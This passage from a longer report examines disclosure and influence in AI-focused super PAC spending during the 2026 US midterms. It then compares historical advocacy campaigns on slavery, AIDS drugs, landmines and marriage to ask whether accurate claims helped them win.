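Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that funds three super PACs. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) reports that by late October the group had given $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats; $7.9 million to Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans; and $1 million to Public First, which works with both parties and passed most of its money to the other two.

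The super PACs reported these gifts, which total $24.3 million, as coming from Public First Action, so the original donors stay anonymous. A few donors gave to the super PACs directly, so their names are public. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* counted six by April, including two Anthropic researchers and Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who gave $500,000. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later gave $1 million. Cohen told Transformer that using a nonprofit to keep other donors anonymous "seems pretty standard."

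Anthropic is the nonprofit's best-known donor, but the nonprofit could not use Anthropic's money for any of this. Anthropic (2026) announced a $20 million gift on February 12 as support for public education and AI safeguards, and did not mention any restriction on election work. Reporters assumed the money would help candidates, and Bloomberg Government's headline that day was *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026).

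Neither Anthropic nor Public First Action corrected this impression for two months. Then a reporter asked Anthropic whether the gift broke the law against political contributions by government contractors, and the company replied that it had barred the group from using the money to influence federal elections. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* argues that the confusion probably helped Public First Action, because politicians and other donors thought it could match its opponents. A legislator who backed an AI bill in March, expecting $20 million of protection, could fairly have complained about not being told of the restriction. When Anthropic gave another $20 million in July, it stated the restriction in the first paragraph of its announcement.

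The restriction is also less strict in practice than it sounds. Public First Action ran ads saying that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking voters to call him about AI safeguards. Such an ad may count as education because it doesn't tell anyone how to vote. A 501(c)(4)'s election work must stay secondary, which lawyers usually take to mean less than half of its spending. If the group spends Anthropic's $40 million on education, it can spend almost $40 million of other people's money on elections. Anthropic's gifts therefore probably raised the legal limit on the group's election spending, even if none of the company's money paid for campaign ads.

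### Leading the Future's donors and suppliers

Leading the Future, the industry's network, is more open about its donors. Its main super PAC reported $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $50 million from their firm, and $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. It gave $20 million each to Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. A voter who saw either group's name on an ad could trace the money to the super PAC and then to its donors.

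The industry network's disclosure also has gaps. The Brockmans gave as individuals, so OpenAI can say it stayed out of the midterms. The network's own 501(c)(4), Build American AI, does not name its donors. As of April, however, Transformer had found no sign that the industry's side was using a nonprofit to fund super PACs, as Public First Action was.

The network is much less open about where its money goes. In a May complaint to the FEC, the watchdog group Campaign Legal Center (2026) said that about 94 percent of American Mission's spending had gone to Summit Ridge Media Group, and about 97 percent of Think Big's to Lantern Production Consultants (unrelated to this report's imaginary Lantern Project). Both companies were registered in Delaware on October 30, 2025. Both use mailbox services in Nevada as addresses, and neither seems to have a website or any client outside the network.

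A political committee must report everyone it pays more than $200 in a year. It can usually leave out the companies its suppliers pay in turn, but only if it deals with the main supplier at arm's length. But the complaint argues that these suppliers are just extensions of the super PACs. The suppliers had received a total of $38.7 million by late October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an investigation by The Intercept. Leading the Future has said its methods are legal. The FEC could not rule on the complaint because it had no quorum.

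Suppliers' names matter because a consultant who works for both a candidate and a super PAC can help them coordinate illegally. The names can also reveal embarrassing connections. In 1996 Woody Jenkins, a Senate candidate in Louisiana, paid for phone banking through his media firm to keep a company linked to the white supremacist David Duke out of his reports. But most voters would learn more from a donor's name than from a media buyer's. The industry's network was more open about who paid than the network that lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top issue in AI policy.

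### The $2 million for Manny Rutinel

Public First Action was least open about a payment to a group outside its own network. Transformer's *An AI safety group hid its election spending through a Latino-focused PAC* revealed that it had given $2 million to Latino Victory Fund, a super PAC that backs Latino candidates. The fund spent $1 million on ads for Manny Rutinel and $1 million on ads against Shannon Bird, his opponent in the Democratic primary for a Colorado US House district where about 40 percent of people are Latino. Rutinel, a state legislator, had sponsored Colorado's AI Act.

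| Date | Event | What voters could find out |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Latino Victory Fund endorses Rutinel | The endorsement |
| June 9 and 16, 2026 | The fund starts running its ads | The fund's name and what it spent |
| June 30 | Rutinel wins the primary | Nothing more |
| July 1 | Transformer reports the gift, and Public First Action confirms it | Where the $2 million came from |
| Later in July | The fund's next report on its donors is due | The same, from an official source |

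This was possible because super PACs must report large ad purchases within a day or two but list their donors only in periodic reports. A donor who gives just after one reporting period closes can stay hidden until after the vote. In Illinois, a group aligned with the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC had recently routed $5.3 million through two other committees and disclosed it only after the primary.

The fund's online ads were mostly about immigration, drug prices and voting rights. One ad attacked Bird over a vote on police cooperation with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and called Rutinel "the proud son of a Latina immigrant." None of the ads appeared to focus on AI.

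Public First Action's spokesperson, Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, confirmed the gift but said the group "did not pay for any particular expenditures" and that the fund had chosen the ads. He expected the fund to report the money on time. His reply leaves open whether both sides understood that the money was for Rutinel. The gift equaled the fund's spending on the race, and the fund had endorsed Rutinel eight months before it bought any ads.

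Latino Victory Fund may be better at turning out voters and more persuasive in that district, which are good reasons to give it money but don't justify keeping quiet about the gift. Public First Action had also supported Scott Wiener's House campaign through another committee, and that support became public well before election day.

The New York Times had reported that House Majority PAC, the Democrats' main super PAC for House races, was discouraging AI groups from spending on Rutinel's race. If so, giving the money quietly may have hidden it from the party as well as from voters. A voter who trusted the ads because a Latino group had paid for them would have had good reason to feel misled, even if the ads were true. Rutinel had been the favorite in prediction markets since December, so he might well have won without the money.

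### Ads that do not mention AI

Koltai, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, studied more than 300 online video ad campaigns for and against candidates in the midterms. Leading the Future funded both Think Big, which praised Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, because he had "fought back against MAGA", and American Mission, which called Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, a "MAGA warrior." Public First Action's super PACs also used opposing messages in Texas, supporting the Republican Carlos De La Cruz with a pro-Trump ad and the Democrat Colin Allred with an anti-Trump one. None of these four ads mentioned AI, and Koltai found that the networks' ads often left it out.

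Each ad may have described its candidate accurately, but viewers would assume that the sponsor shared their opinion of Trump, when it had paid for ads expressing both opinions. Ads must name the committee that paid for them, but viewers who read a name like "Jobs and Democracy" will not think of AI safety.

Candidates usually know who is spending money on their race. A member of Congress can easily find out that an AI group spent $1 million on it, and will probably remember that when an AI bill comes up. Voters who saw only an ad about Trump or drug prices don't know to watch that vote. A network can therefore influence AI policy without persuading any voters about AI.

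The most expensive example was in New York City. Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act on AI safety, ran in the Democratic primary for an open House seat. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Think Big's ads attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company whose software ICE uses. Bores said he had quit over the ICE work. The attack was odd coming from this network, since American Mission had received $250,000 from a company that appears to belong to a co-founder of Palantir.

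Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry defeated a prominent opponent without gaining an obvious ally. Its spending may still have discouraged legislators elsewhere from writing AI bills. Bores said afterwards that the money "really served to elevate the issue of AI."

### The case for discretion

Campaign professionals would find much of this ordinary. Using a 501(c)(4) to fund a super PAC is legal and common, and groups focused on other issues also run ads on whatever moves voters. A family worried about rent may not want to hear about model audits, so a sponsor that insists on discussing them may waste its money. Voters also choose a representative for every issue at once, so an accurate ad about a candidate's record on drug prices helps voters even if the sponsor cares about something else.

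Donors may also have good reasons to stay anonymous. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that Alabama could not force the civil rights group to hand over its membership list. Members had lost jobs and faced threats after their names became public. An engineer who gives to an AI safety group today might fear for their career, and a company might fear losing government contracts.

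But that ruling protected ordinary members of an association from a hostile state government, and large donors to election ads have a weaker claim to such protection. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) and again in *Citizens United*, the Court upheld disclosure of campaign money but allowed exceptions for groups that can show their donors are likely to face threats or reprisals. Public First Action has not publicly argued that its donors face this risk. It told Transformer only that it does not comment on donors.

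The most serious argument against openness is that if only one side practices it, that side could lose the election. In a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate if they knew an AI super PAC was helping that candidate. Guardrails Alliance, which campaigns against the industry, paid for the poll, and people do not always vote as they say they will. But if the result is even roughly right, a candidate would lose votes when such a sponsor is open about its support. The larger that loss, the stronger the evidence that voters care who is paying and would probably feel misled if they learned too late.

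The spending figures allow a rough estimate of how much money openness would have cost. Public First Action's unnamed donors supplied up to $24.3 million of the $44.4 million that Gage counted on the side of regulation. If all of them had refused to give openly, that side would have had about $20 million, less than the industry's $27.9 million. If the donors of a quarter of that money had refused, it would have had about $38 million and stayed well ahead. Nobody outside the group knows which estimate is closer to the truth. Leading the Future also had just over $20 million left at the end, so it could have spent more in a closer contest.

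### Who won

The table covers the Bores race and seven closely watched general election races. Most of the figures come from Sataua and from White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026).

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, primary | Public First: $15 million for Bores (D). Leading the Future: $8.1 million against him | Bores lost |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First Action: $2 million through Latino Victory Fund in the primary. Its network: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Rutinel (D) won |
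| South Carolina, Senate | Super PACs linked to Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| Florida 25th District | Leading the Future: $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D). Public First: $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary | Marques lost in November |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in the primary. Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her | Buckhout lost in November |
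| Montana 1st District | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | Flint conceded |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: about $270,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |

Democrats won six of the seven general election races, whichever side the AI money was on. Franzen (2026) reports in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* that the party took at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from Republicans. All eleven candidates opposed by Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance lost, according to Gage. That record is less impressive than it sounds, because groups critical of the industry had aimed most of their attacks at Republicans, who were losing almost everywhere that year.

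Suppose a Republican would normally win a district by 4 points. A national swing of 9 points turns that into a loss by 5, and an ad that shifts the margin by 1 point makes it a loss by 6. The sponsor can say that its target lost, but the target would have lost without the ad. The ad decides the race only if the target would otherwise have won by less than 1 point. Buckhout lost by about 3 points, Graham by more than 4, and Singer and Flint by more than 5. Few ads have effects that large. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average persuasive effect of zero in general elections.

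The wave makes it just as hard to show that ads failed. Graham might have lost by more without the $4.8 million. She might also have lost by less, because her opponent used the money against her and called her "Data Center Darline." Primaries are a better test because party loyalty matters less in them. But Bores lost even though AI groups spent far more for him than against him, and Rutinel was already ahead. A network could test its ads by showing them in randomly chosen parts of a district and comparing the votes there with those in the rest of the district.

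Win rates can also mislead when a group mostly backs favorites. According to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), the cryptocurrency network Fairshake, whose methods Leading the Future copied, advertised a success rate of about 92 percent. It had won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also spent most of its general election money on safe seats, according to Wired reporting cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

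### Reconciling the totals

News reports gave very different figures for AI spending, mainly because they counted different things. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) counts only the two main networks and only the primaries. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) counts only groups that favor the industry. The largest total for AI alone, from *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (Campaign Legal Center, 2026), covers donations, whether spent or not.

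| Figure | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $250 million | Spending by crypto and AI super PACs together | White |
| Over $180 million | Gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and nonprofits, by September | Campaign Legal Center |
| $79 million | Spending by AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats | Sataua |
| $72.3 million | Spending by AI-focused super PACs up to November 6 | Gage |
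| $50.7 million | Spending by the two main networks in primaries | Sledge |
| Over $29 million | Spending by pro-industry groups up to late October | Rouhandeh |

Crypto accounts for about $170 million of the largest figure, leaving about $80 million for AI, which is consistent with the $79 million total. The $79 million and $72.3 million totals probably differ because the two trackers include different committees. Gifts exceed spending partly because Leading the Future had money left over, and partly because some gifts, including at least the first $20 million from Anthropic, went to nonprofits for work other than elections.

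People who add up the filings themselves can easily count the same money twice. Of the roughly $52 million that Leading the Future's main super PAC had paid out by late October, $40 million went to Think Big and American Mission, which then reported the same money as their own spending. People can also miss money. A tracker that covers only AI-focused committees would leave out the $2 million for Rutinel, because Latino Victory Fund isn't an AI-focused committee.

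### Does winning on other issues give a mandate on AI?

Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that voters backed AI guardrails in the election and that Democrats can't wait until 2028 to deliver them. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts," although two of its own candidates, Singer and Marques, also lost.

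Journalists disagreed about how much AI affected the election results. *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech*, in The Information, attributes the Democrats' victories at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) concludes that AI does not seem to have decided people's votes, except in certain local races and ballot measures. These views are compatible if AI added to a general discontent that would have defeated many Republicans anyway.

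Rutinel can legitimately vote for AI safety laws in Congress. He sponsored such laws in Colorado, and he said in a debate that the state needed someone who would "stand up to these artificial intelligence companies." Representatives also vote on hundreds of subjects that played no part in their election. But $2 million of ads about immigration and drug prices can't show that his voters want AI safety laws.

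Polls are better evidence of what the public wants than election results are. In a September CNN poll cited by Rouhandeh, more than 75 percent of Americans had fears or concerns about the growth of AI. A lobbyist can honestly tell a senator that most people are worried and that Rutinel agrees with them, but not that Colorado sent him to Washington to regulate AI. Leading the Future likewise can't honestly say that its winners in safe seats were elected to reduce regulation, because their voters were rarely asked whether they wanted that.

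## Which movements stayed accurate and still won?

Mary Hunt's alcohol lessons and the Enough Project's minerals law both succeeded politically by relying on claims that turned out to be wrong. Four other campaigns got most of what they asked for while relying mainly on claims that proved accurate: the British campaign against the slave trade, AIDS treatment activism, the International Campaign to Ban Landmines and the American campaign for same-sex marriage. Each of these four still made at least one mistake or simplification that critics could fairly hold against it.

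### The slave trade

Twelve men, most of them Quakers, formed a committee in London in May 1787. British ships were carrying tens of thousands of Africans across the Atlantic every year, and British colonies in the Caribbean held hundreds of thousands of people in slavery. In June the committee discussed which of the two evils to attack and chose only the slave trade.

Thomas Clarkson, who did most of the committee's research, recorded that members feared they would fail on both counts if they tried to abolish the slave trade and slavery together. Parliament clearly had the right to regulate commerce, but colonial legislatures might dispute its right to interfere on plantations. The navy and customs officers could stop ships, while nobody in London could check what happened on a Caribbean island. A campaign against the trade also left the planters' existing property alone. Members expected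 slavery to weaken anyway, because planters who could no longer buy Africans would have to treat the people they already held better.

Granville Sharp, who had fought slavery in the English courts since the 1760s, wanted to oppose slavery itself, but the rest of the committee outvoted him. The decision let the committee truthfully deny its opponents' constant accusation that it was asking Parliament to free the slaves. Many members did hope that freedom would eventually follow, but a planter who later learned of those hopes would probably not have been surprised.

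Clarkson then rode to Bristol, Liverpool and other ports to collect evidence. Defenders of the trade argued that it trained sailors whom the navy would need in wartime. Clarkson checked this claim against muster rolls, the crew lists that captains had to file in port, which recorded who had died. He eventually traced what had happened to about 20,000 sailors.

His comparison with ships sailing to Newfoundland shows how careful he was. He had heard that 83 of these ships lost 26 men in a year of extraordinary storms. He looked up four other years and found that they had normally lost about one man for every 12 ships, or one for every eight if he included the storm year. He calculated that two slave ships would typically lose more sailors than 83 Newfoundland ships. He could have made the contrast look far larger by generalizing from the Brothers, a slave ship that had lost 32 men on its previous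 voyage. Historians working from similar records have since found that close to a fifth of the crew died on a typical British slaving voyage.

Parliament held its own inquiries between 1788 and 1791, and witnesses from both sides testified. Campaigners condensed this testimony for the public in pamphlets such as the *Short Sketch of the Evidence for the Abolition of the Slave Trade*, and anyone who doubted a quotation could look for it in the official record. The committee's most famous image, a plan of the slave ship Brookes, showed about 480 people packed onto the decks. The ship's former surgeon said it had carried more than 600.

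In 1792 the public sent Parliament 519 petitions against the slave trade, with about 390,000 signatures. The House of Commons voted 230 to 85 to end the trade, but only after the home secretary, Henry Dundas, had added the word "gradually". The House of Lords then delayed the measure until it lapsed. Parliament finally abolished the trade in 1807, a year after the Foreign Slave Trade Act had banned part of it.

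The committee was right that the navy could enforce a ban on British ships, but wrong about what would happen on the plantations. The enslaved population of the British Caribbean fell by more than a tenth between 1807 and 1834, because deaths continued to outnumber births in most colonies. Slavery did not die out, and abolitionists had to start a second campaign in 1823 to end it. Historians also still disagree about where Olaudah Equiano, one of the movement's best-known witnesses, was born. He described being kidnapped in Africa as a child, but a baptismal record and a navy muster roll both give his birthplace as Carolina.

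### AIDS drugs

The AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power (ACT UP) formed in New York in March 1987, the same month the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first AIDS drug, AZT. In its first flyer, ACT UP demanded the immediate release of eight experimental drugs. Only one of them, ddC, ever won approval as a treatment for HIV, so the activists judged evidence poorly at first.

Members of ACT UP/New York improved by studying. Iris Long, a chemist, taught other members how drug research worked, and members without scientific training read trial protocols and attended medical conferences. In 1989 the group presented researchers with *A National AIDS Treatment Research Agenda*, which proposed new designs for clinical trials and listed past failures in drug development. It also called for a "parallel track" that would give promising drugs to people who could not join a trial while the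 trial continued. Anthony Fauci, who directed the government's AIDS research, endorsed the parallel track that June.

The sociologist Steven Epstein studied how people with no credentials came to influence medical research. Epstein (1995), in *The Construction of Lay Expertise*, describes four tactics:

- Activists learned the vocabulary and methods of the field, so researchers could not dismiss them as ignorant.
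- They spoke for patients, whose cooperation every trial needed.
- They combined moral arguments with scientific ones. Excluding women from trials was unfair, for example, and it also left doctors ignorant of how drugs affected women.
- They took sides in disputes that scientists were already having, such as whether trials should enroll only uncomplicated cases or people like those whom doctors actually treated.

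The second tactic gave researchers a practical reason to listen to activists, who knew what patients did between appointments. Some people in early AIDS trials shared their pills or secretly bought other drugs. Suppose a drug cuts deaths from 20 percent to 10 percent, but 30 percent of the placebo group get hold of it anyway. Deaths in that group fall to 17 percent, and the difference shrinks from 10 points to 7. The sample a trial needs grows with the inverse square of the difference, so researchers would need about twice as many patients. Activists could tell researchers how to design a trial that people were willing to follow honestly, so that researchers would get an answer sooner.

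In 1992, under pressure from activists, the FDA adopted a procedure called accelerated approval. It lets the agency approve a drug for a deadly disease because the drug improves a laboratory measurement, before anyone has proved that it extends life. For HIV, the usual measurement was the number of CD4 cells, the immune cells the virus destroys.

### The dispute over saquinavir

Some of ACT UP's best-informed members left in 1992 to form the Treatment Action Group (TAG). A year later, Concorde, a British and French trial, gave them a reason to doubt the procedure they had pushed for. Among 1,749 people with HIV but no symptoms, those who took AZT early had CD4 counts about 30 cells higher than those who waited, but they did not live longer.

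In 1994 the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche prepared to seek accelerated approval for saquinavir, the first of a new class of drugs called protease inhibitors. Its evidence came from a six-month trial in which 200 patients took the drug and gained 25 to 50 CD4 cells, according to *Protease Inhibited*, an article in the HIV magazine *POZ*. A gain of about the same size had come with little benefit to patients in the Concorde trial.

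The Treatment Action Group (TAG) asked the FDA to wait before approving saquinavir. Its *Letter to David Kessler, US FDA*, sent that June, warned that once the drug was approved, researchers would feel ethically bound to test later drugs against it "despite the lack of demonstrated clinical benefit." Doctors would then be comparing one drug of unknown value with another. POZ later called this the first time any AIDS activist had said "not so fast" about a drug's approval.

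TAG proposed a trial of 18,000 people that would compare two doses of saquinavir with a placebo and run for two to five years, according to Time's *Let's Not Be Too Hasty*. It would test only whether adding the drug to a patient's usual treatment delayed AIDS or death. It had to be that large because the benefit might be small. With 6,000 people in each of three groups, researchers would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in deaths from 10 percent to 8.5 percent. With 100 people in each of two groups, they would usually miss even a drug that cut deaths in half.

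More than 50 organizations united against TAG's request. Project Inform, a San Francisco treatment group, was among the critics. Its founder, Martin Delaney, had joined a hepatitis trial that cured him but damaged the nerves in his feet, and he considered that a fair deal, according to Times Higher Education's *The guinea pigs who fashioned their trials*. Delaney thought that patients should decide which risks to take, and that people who expected to die within two years could hardly be asked to wait five for an answer. TAG's Gregg Gonsalves replied that doctors still could not tell patients when to start or stop AZT, years after its approval. "We shouldn't make the same mistakes with protease inhibitors," he said, according to POZ's *TAG, ACT UP in Hot Fax War*.

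Roche rejected the large trial. By February 1995 the rival groups had reconciled and were jointly asking the company to give saquinavir to patients who had run out of treatment options. *Position Paper on Accelerated Approval for INVIRASE Brand Saquinavir* (Harrington, 1995) set out TAG's conditions for supporting approval, including that well-designed trials that could show whether the drug prolonged life were already under way. The FDA granted saquinavir accelerated approval that December.

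TAG was right that the evidence was thin. The body absorbed only about 4 percent of a dose of the original capsules, and doctors soon preferred other protease inhibitors. Treatment Action Group's collection of its own documents, *Ten Texts on Saquinavir* (2012), is subtitled "Its Rapid Rise & Fall." But TAG's proposed trial would probably have been a mistake. Combinations that included protease inhibitors proved so effective in 1996 that American AIDS deaths fell by more than 40 percent the following year, when thousands of participants in TAG's trial might still have been taking a placebo. A rival company had meanwhile shown a better way to get the evidence. It tested its own protease inhibitor, ritonavir, on about 1,090 very sick patients and found within months that the drug saved lives.

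The dispute is still good evidence of TAG's honesty, because the group used the expertise its allies respected to tell them something they hated hearing. Later patient groups have not always followed its example. The Nation's *Patient Rights Groups Are Learning the Wrong Lessons From ACT UP* criticizes groups for "parroting" drug companies' talking points to get unproven drugs approved.

### Landmines

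A handful of organizations launched the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) in October 1992. It called for a complete ban on antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or touches them, and for more money to clear mines and help survivors. By 1999 it had over 1,400 member organizations in 90 countries, including veterans', religious, medical and women's groups, according to Landmine Monitor's *International Campaign to Ban Landmines* (1999). The coalition could be this broad because its demand was simple. The campaign did not seek to ban anti-vehicle mines, although some German members wanted it to.

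Surgeons who had treated mine victims and engineers who had cleared minefields supplied much of the evidence against landmines. Armies replied that mines were militarily necessary, so the International Committee of the Red Cross asked military experts to examine how mines had performed in past wars. The resulting 1996 study found little evidence that antipersonnel mines had ever decided a campaign. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged governments to negotiate a ban and return to Ottawa within about a year to sign it (the Canadian Museum for Human Rights' *Jody Williams and the campaign to ban landmines*). In December 1997, 122 countries signed the ban.

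The campaign's best-known statistic was wrong, or at least unsupported. United Nations and US government documents had put the number of mines in the ground at around 100 million. The Norwegian Nobel Committee (1997) wrote of "probably over one hundred million" when it gave the ICBL and its coordinator, Jody Williams, the Peace Prize that October. On November 29, days before the signing, the medical coordinator of the Red Cross's own campaign for a ban, Giannou (1997), listed this figure among several "fictions" in *Antipersonnel landmines*. Another was that most victims were civilians, which Giannou said was true after wars but not during most of them.

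The ICBL then set up Landmine Monitor to check whether governments were keeping their promises. More than 80 researchers gathered information in over 100 countries and reviewed one another's drafts, and Landmine Monitor's *Introduction* (1999) invited governments to send corrections. In the same first report, *Humanitarian Mine Action* (1999) lowered the campaign's own global estimate to between 60 and 70 million mines and explained some of the errors. A survey suggested that 2 million was a more realistic figure for Egypt than 23 million, because officials had apparently counted all kinds of munitions as mines. According to Landmine Monitor's *Mine Action* (2005), the estimates of 100 million or more "have been discredited," and most experts had stopped counting mines and started measuring land.

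The error did little harm to the argument, because people could not farm land they suspected of being mined, however few mines it held. In 1996 deminers spent three months clearing a village in Mozambique that all 10,000 of its inhabitants had abandoned, and found four mines.

Landmine Monitor's chapter *Banning Landmines* (1999) openly reported bad news about the treaty as well as good. Its "most disturbing finding" was that three signatories, Angola, Guinea-Bissau and Senegal, had apparently used mines in 1998. It also reported that the number of countries producing antipersonnel mines had fallen from 54 to 16, and that researchers could not find a single significant shipment between countries in 1998 or early 1999. It said the decline in mine use was "arguably" due mainly to the movement.

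Its new numbers were not always reliable. It estimated that countries had stockpiled more than 250 million antipersonnel mines, two and a half times the usual estimate, and that China held 110 million of them. China said in 2014 that it had fewer than 5 million. Destruction of old stocks might explain part of the gap, but the original estimate was probably much too high.

The report for 2026 had more bad news than good. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) summarizes its findings that mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, and that Ukraine, which is bound by the treaty, had used mines against Russia. Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland had left the treaty, citing the threat from Russia. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian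 disarmament treaty. The campaign published this bad news when it could have protected its reputation for success by focusing on the 162 countries that remain.

### Marriage

In 1983 Evan Wolfson wrote a thesis at Harvard Law School arguing that same-sex couples had a right to marry. He founded Freedom to Marry in 2003 to win that right across the United States. According to Freedom to Marry, Wolfson believed that the language of marriage, such as love and commitment, could change how Americans thought about gay people. But advocates spent years talking mainly about the 1,138 federal rights and benefits that came with marriage, and they kept losing state ballot votes, including California's in 2008.

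Researchers at Third Way, a centrist think tank, thought the message was part of the problem. They asked people why "couples like you" might want to marry. *Talking to the Middle* reports that 58 percent chose a public acknowledgment of love and commitment, while 22 percent chose rights and benefits. Advocates who talked about hospital visits and taxes might therefore have implied that gay couples wanted something different from everyone else. Third Way's *Marriage Equality* adds that people who thought gay couples married for love were much more likely to support their right to marry.

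The belief in that last finding could be a result of support rather than its cause, since people who already liked gay couples would probably credit them with better motives. But the campaign had other evidence. HuffPost's *The Marriage Movement's Secret Weapon* reports that organizations that normally guarded their polling shared more than 85 studies from about half a dozen states, and the pollster who reviewed them reached the same conclusion. In early 2011, Freedom to Marry and its partners launched a national campaign about commitment, described in *Why Marriage Matters* (Erickson, 2011).

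The new message was true but incomplete. Gay couples wanted to marry for love, and they also wanted the legal benefits. In a 2013 Pew survey, 84 percent of LGBT Americans called love a very important reason to marry, and 46 percent said the same of legal rights and benefits. The campaign did not hide the legal motive. The case that overturned the federal ban on recognizing same-sex marriages, also in 2013, began with a widow's demand for a refund of $363,053 in estate tax. A voter persuaded by an advertisement about commitment had little reason to feel cheated on learning that married couples also get tax benefits.

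The claim that gay couples marry for the same reasons as everyone else was still a simplification. In Pew's survey, only 23 percent of the general public called rights and benefits very important, half the share among LGBT adults, who had more reason to think about what they lacked. *The Chief Engine of Change*, in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, more fairly describes rights and benefits as "only part of what was at stake."

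Gay activists had argued since the 1980s over whether marriage should be the test of which families deserved protection. Hunter (2019) argues that the marriage campaign's messages drew attention away from the material harm of exclusion and from the many other kinds of family. Once same-sex couples could marry everywhere, some employers stopped insuring their workers' unmarried partners.

The Supreme Court ruled five to four in June 2015 that same-sex couples throughout the country could marry. Freedom to Marry closed within a year. Its staff could have found a new cause and kept their jobs, as the polio foundation's leaders did in 1958, but they had told donors that the organization existed to win marriage.

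### Did accuracy cause success?

These histories show that an accurate campaign can win. They do not show that accuracy was the reason, because each had other advantages.

| Campaign | Other causes of success | Best evidence that accuracy helped |
|---|---|---|
| Slave trade | War with France, a sympathetic prime minister, mass petitions | Official inquiries supported its main claims |
| AIDS drugs | Support from drug companies and opponents of regulation | Officials adopted specific proposals |
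| Landmines | Friendly governments, the end of the Cold War, Princess Diana | Doctors and deminers answered military objections |
| Marriage | Court rulings, rising public support | Weak; the research tested which messages worked |

The British campaign against the slave trade is the clearest warning against crediting a movement's victory to its accuracy alone. Parliament had most of the campaign's evidence by 1791, when the Commons rejected abolition by 163 votes to 88. The Commons rejected abolition again in 1796, by four votes, and in 1805, then approved it overwhelmingly in 1807. The evidence barely changed over those years, so it can't explain why so many votes changed. In the 1790s, war with revolutionary France and the slave uprising in what is now Haiti made every reform look dangerous. By 1806, the war had given abolitionists a patriotic argument, and they had allies in the government.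 Accurate evidence may still have kept the cause alive for twenty years, until politics changed.

AIDS activists are a better comparison, because some of the same people won and then lost. They first won faster access to drugs, which suited drug companies that wanted to sell their products sooner and Vice President Dan Quayle's Council on Competitiveness, which wanted less regulation. In 1994 TAG's members knew even more about trials, but they were asking for slower approval, and they lost because the drug's maker and most patient groups opposed them. Their expertise had helped them get meetings and shape the details of the earlier reforms, but it could not overcome that much opposition.

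Governments that signed the landmine treaty mostly gave up a weapon they could manage without, while the United States, Russia and China stayed out. The Baltic states, Finland and Poland left when they decided they needed mines again. Although 19 of the 36 former producers that signed had already restricted production, the other 17 had not, so the treaty did have some effect of its own.

Public support for same-sex marriage was also rising before the new message could have had much effect. Gallup recorded 27 percent in 1996, 44 percent in May 2010 and 53 percent in May 2011, only a few months after the national campaign began. Just before the Supreme Court's ruling, 37 states allowed same-sex marriage, 26 of them because of court decisions and only three because of a popular vote. Judges may notice public opinion, but they were deciding legal questions about rights, which the new advertisements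 avoided. The Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Funding Research for Advocacy* praises the research but says it would be "an oversimplification" to attribute the victory to messaging.

These four movements are famous because they won, which also makes them a biased sample. The five campaigns that made false or unsupported claims, from Hunt's to the Enough Project's, got their policies too. Both groups therefore have a 100 percent success rate, and comparing them can't show whether accuracy helps. The comparison leaves out campaigns that told the truth and lost, such as the Committee of Fifty, whose accurate criticism did not overturn Hunt's laws.

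Researchers could get better evidence by listing every campaign that sought a new law in, say, ten countries over a decade and comparing how often the accurate and inaccurate ones won. The people grading each campaign's claims for accuracy would not know the results. If inaccurate campaigns won 10 percent of the time and accurate ones 20 percent, the study would need about 200 of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference. It would also have to separate the effect of accuracy from the effects of money and staff, since a rich organization can afford both fact-checkers and lobbyists.

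### What the four campaigns had in common

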